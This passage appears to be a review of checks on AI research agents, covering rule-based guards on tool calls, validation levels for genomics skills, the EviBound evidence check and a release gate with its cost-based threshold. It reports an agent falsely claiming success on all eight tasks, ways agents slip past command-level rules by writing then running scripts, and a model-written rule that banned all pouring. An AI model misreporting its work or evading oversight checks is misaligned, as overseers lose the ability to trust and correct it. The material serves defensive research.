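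Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them from a tenth of the cases. Its rules flagged 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones. In a test with a household robot, a rule meant to prevent spills banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, notes that no evaluation of a comparable system had measured how often rules extracted by a model contain each kind of defect.

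### How behaviour rules fail

A rule that checks a command for dangerous text can miss the same action in another form. An agent may write a script in one step and run it in the next, or start a harmless-looking program that loads a harmful file. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a benchmark of 190 simulated runs based on direct violations and these two indirect methods. It proposes enforcing the rules in the operating system, which handles a program's access to files regardless of which command started it.

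What the harness checked may also change before the agent acts on it. On shared storage, for example, another job could replace a script just after the harness approved it. The harness could hash the script when it checks it and again just before running it, then compare the two hashes, which is more reliable than trusting the file's name.

Stricter monitoring tends to interrupt more legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless ones. Recorded runs in which no action was blocked may not show how a check would perform in use, because blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*).

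*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks before an action could raise task success rather than lower it, because they blocked actions that would have silently corrupted data beyond recovery. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar checks and found no significant effect. It also notes that each enforcement system it reviewed, including AgentSpec, came with its own benchmark, which makes their results hard to compare.

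Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes its rules as an executable statement of a policy, not proof that the policy is complete.

### The empty file that gave normal results

A command can be harmless and run as intended, yet produce a wrong result. Corpas and colleagues describe a case in ClawBio, a library of genomics skills for agents. One skill uses a person's genetic data to predict how they will respond to medicines. When a computational biologist gave it a file that contained no genetic data, it returned "all-normal" results, with recommended dosages for 51 drugs.

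None of the checks described so far would have caught this unless someone had written a rule for it. The skill was genuine, the command was permitted and the program finished without an error. The missing check was simply whether the file contained any data. Corpas and colleagues later tested the current version on empty, malformed and content-free files, and it halted each time with an explicit error, so the agent or the researcher can see that the analysis failed.

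They propose three levels of validation, depending on what someone will do with the result:

| Level | Intended use | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research grade | Exploring hypotheses | Tests with empty, malformed and unusual files, a basic log, and a researcher's review of every output |
| Benchmarked | Publishable analyses | All of the above, plus published performance on public reference data, with confidence intervals and known failures |
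| Clinical grade | Patient care | All of the above, plus validation at independent sites, locked software versions and a full audit trail |

They judged that the published evidence placed all four genomics systems they surveyed at research grade, though two were approaching the benchmarked level. By this standard, an agent can help a researcher explore an idea, but its output needs more evidence before it goes into a paper.

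Checking a file's format is not enough. Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent may combine positions from two versions of the human reference genome. The resulting file would pass a format check, but some variants would be in the wrong place. A fabricated dataset can also pass.

Researchers can test whether a check works by giving it something it should reject. Barnes recommends breaking the code, for instance by reversing a "less than" sign, and confirming that at least one test fails. This matters most when one agent has written both the analysis and its tests, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. Barnes also advises generating the tests with a deterministic script where possible instead of asking an agent to judge the output.

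### Reported success without a record

An agent may also report a result that it never produced. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave eight machine-learning tasks to a system running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and prompted it to reflect on and criticise its own work. The system claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of them.

EviBound adds a check before the run and another after it. Before the run, the agent must state what will count as evidence: an identifier for the run, the expected files, and measurements with acceptable ranges. The software rejects vague entries and placeholders. Afterwards, it queries MLflow, a program that records machine-learning experiments, and confirms that

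- the run exists;
- its status is "finished";
- the promised files are present;
- any required measurements fall within their ranges.

With both checks, seven tasks were verified and the software blocked the eighth before it ran. The eight tasks took 26 minutes instead of 24.

The contrast between none verified and seven verified is less striking than it looks, because the first system didn't have to record anything in MLflow, so a missing record doesn't prove that it hadn't done the work. Chen also tried the later check alone and reports that two of eight claims were false, but the check rejected both, so neither would have reached a report. The earlier check mainly added a chance to correct bad plans before spending time on them. It may also have blocked useful work, since the one task it stopped was verified under the later check alone. Small differences mean little because each task ran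 only once per system.

EviBound confirms that evidence exists but doesn't check whether it is correct. The agent's own code writes the files and measurements, and a wrong number within the permitted range would pass.

### A gate between the workflow and its users

Acharya and colleagues designed a more complete check on results, published in October 2026. They treat each result as something to release or withhold, and a finished file doesn't count as released until it appears on an official list. Their system works in seven steps:

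1. **Fix the terms.** Before the run, a contract sets the scientific targets, tolerances, checks, permitted repairs and budget. Nothing in the system may loosen a tolerance to make a result pass.
2. **Keep every version.** Each attempt creates a new version with a fingerprint of its contents and a list of the versions it used. Failed attempts stay in the history.
3. **Run the mandatory checks.** If a check fails, crashes or is missing, the version is blocked whatever its estimated risk.
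4. **Contain the failure.** The block extends to everything computed from that version, while unaffected branches of the workflow carry on.
5. **Recover.** The system may retry the step, use an approved alternative, repair it or recompute it from corrected inputs, up to three attempts per step.
6. **Estimate the risk.** A statistical model estimates the probability that a final result is invalid, using the checks so far and, in one version, the history of its inputs. The system can run optional checks, called validators, to learn more.
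7. **Release or withhold.** The system re-examines everything the result depends on and releases it only if the risk is below a threshold. If later evidence discredits a released result, it records a retraction.

One of their development runs illustrates steps 2 to 5. The workflow analysed a published table comparing methods for finding genetic variants. The researchers had swapped two labels in the working copy, and all seven steps of the workflow passed their mandatory checks. The unreleased report named 50 base pairs as the best value for the padding setting, with a score of 0.284 against 0.247 for 100 base pairs.

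A correction to the table then arrived. The system marked the table and all six versions built from it as invalid, rebuilt the table and recomputed the rest. The best setting was now 100 base pairs, with 0.269 against 0.262. Without a record of which versions had used which, the old report could have stayed in place, as in Barnes's example of a change at step 2 that leaves step 8 out of date.

### How the release threshold follows from the costs

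Let $p$ be the estimated probability that a result is invalid. Let $\lambda_I$ be the cost of releasing an invalid result and $\lambda_W$ the cost of leaving the user without a valid one. Withholding always costs $\lambda_W$. Releasing costs nothing if the result is valid. If it is invalid, the user suffers the harm of a false result and still has no valid one, so the cost is $\lambda_I + \lambda_W$. The expected losses are therefore

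$$L(\text{withhold}) = \lambda_W, \qquad L(\text{release}) = (\lambda_I + \lambda_W)\,p.$$

Releasing is better when $(\lambda_I + \lambda_W)\,p < \lambda_W$, which means that $p$ must be below

$$p^* = \frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_I + \lambda_W}.$$

Suppose an invalid release has a loss of 9 and a withheld result has a loss of 1. The threshold is then $p^* = 1/(9+1) = 0.1$. At a 5% risk, releasing a result has an expected loss of $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, which is less than 1, so the system releases it. At a 20% risk, the expected loss is 2, so the system withholds it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Acharya and colleagues set the loss for an invalid release at five times that for a withheld result, which gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%.

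Running a validator may be better than either choice. In their development data, the validator caught 84.2% of invalid versions and raised no false alarms. For the result with a 20% risk, it would raise an alarm with probability $0.2 \times 0.842 = 0.168$, and the system would then withhold the result at a cost of 1. If the validator passed the result, the remaining risk would be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.158}{1 - 0.168} \approx 0.038.$$

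That is below the threshold, so the system would release the result, with an expected loss of 0.38. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss is about $0.168 \times 1 + 0.832 \times 0.38 \approx 0.48$, plus the loss from running the validator. Since withholding has a loss of 1, the validator is worth running if it adds less than about 0.52.

A research group can use the formula to make its priorities explicit, but it still has to decide how bad each outcome would be. A wrong figure in an exploratory plot may be a nuisance, whereas a wrong drug dosage could injure someone. The probability estimate also has to be reliable, or the threshold will be of little use.

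### Results on 60 held-out cases

Acharya and colleagues tested the system on two workflows, one for the table of variant-finding methods and one for a standard epidemic model. Each workflow had a shared first step and two branches that each ended in one result, so the 60 test cases covered 120 requested results. The researchers left some cases clean and injected faults into others, such as an outdated input or an error in the shared step. Separate code, which the workflow couldn't access, checked whether each released result was correct.

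| Policy | Valid results delivered (of 120) | Invalid results released | Validators added | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks, stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 0 | 13.00 |
| Run all checks, stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 0 | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules with recovery, no validators used | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk estimate from the result's own checks | 51 | 0 | 235 | 15.80 |
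| Risk estimate that includes the history of inputs | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
| Validate every candidate | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| Validate at random, about as often as the fuller risk estimate | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

Containing failures and recovering from them increased the number of valid results delivered, while validation prevented invalid ones from being released. The fixed rules allowed for validators, but the condition for using them was never met, and 37 invalid results were released. When every candidate was validated, no invalid results were released. The same was true with the fuller risk estimate, which used 31% fewer validators but delivered 12 fewer valid results.

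It is less clear whether the risk estimate selected the right results to validate. Random validation at about the same rate released only three invalid results, and 60 cases are too few to show whether the two methods differ. The researchers also added the comparisons with random and universal validation after seeing the main results.

A policy can avoid invalid releases by withholding nearly everything. The risk estimate that did not include the history of inputs delivered only 2 of 60 valid results from the published table and withheld even the clean ones. A release gate therefore needs a measure of useful output as well as an error rate.

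Adding a language model brought no measurable benefit. Acharya and colleagues ran 540 further trials with three open-weight models, which chose repairs from a fixed menu and reviewed results before release. Outcomes with two of the models were identical to those without a model. With the third, Gemma 3, the fuller risk policy delivered 84 valid results instead of 100.

The models approved all 846 candidates they reviewed, including 132 invalid ones. This is weak evidence about their judgement, because the system showed them only candidates with no open problem and instructed them in the prompt to approve exactly those. The models were also small compared with current ones and had few choices. The trials show that the gate's safety did not depend on a model, but not whether a stronger model with more freedom could help.

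### Why injected faults are not attackers

Acharya and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and they did not test it against an attacker. The same team designed the faults and the validators. Every faulty case had an approved repair that would restore the right answer, but a researcher with a fabricated dataset may have no clean copy to go back to.

An attacker can also choose changes that the validators don't cover. A row-count check would catch a planted instruction to drop rows, but not one to alter values. The risk estimate offers little extra protection, because its probabilities describe the mix of faults the researchers injected. Ray points out more generally that a guard calibrated on harmless cases loses its guarantee when someone deliberately disguises an action.

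The gate is also vulnerable to the code it checks. Acharya and colleagues state that the boundary around their running workflow is "not an operating-system sandbox". If a malicious package runs under the same account as the gate, it might change the checks, the history or the list of released results. A research group could reduce this risk by running the gate under a separate account and keeping the gate's files where the workflow can't write.

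Even a well-protected gate checks results only after the analysis has run. If a package steals the researcher's archive token during installation, withholding the final table won't recover it. The pre-install check can prevent that theft, but it can't verify that the finished table is right. If harmful code passes the pre-install check, a sandbox is still needed to limit what it can reach before the gate checks the results.

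### Replaying a run from its log

When a check fails, or an error is discovered months later, someone has to work out what the agent did. Running the agent again may not help, because the model can make different choices. Acharya and colleagues found that even with the model's randomness turned off, repeated calls could produce different text, although the decisions stayed the same.

They therefore logged every prompt and response and built a tool that replays a run with the recorded responses instead of calling the model. It reproduced all 540 trials byte for byte. This kind of replay would still work if a provider withdrew the model, but it couldn't show what another model would have done.

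Corpas and colleagues want every genomics agent to have such a replay mode, particularly for clinical audits. Barnes adds that a log of the agent's activity isn't enough, because researchers also edit files by hand. He recommends recording every change to a file and when it happened, no matter who or what made it.

Most systems do not publish enough for an outsider to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records that reproduction requires.

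Replaying a run requires the original data and software as well as the model's responses. If the run included a malicious package, the replay could run it again, so the replay should also run in a sandbox. A faithful replay repeats the original mistakes, but it lets a colleague see which file a false result came from and when the agent chose that file.
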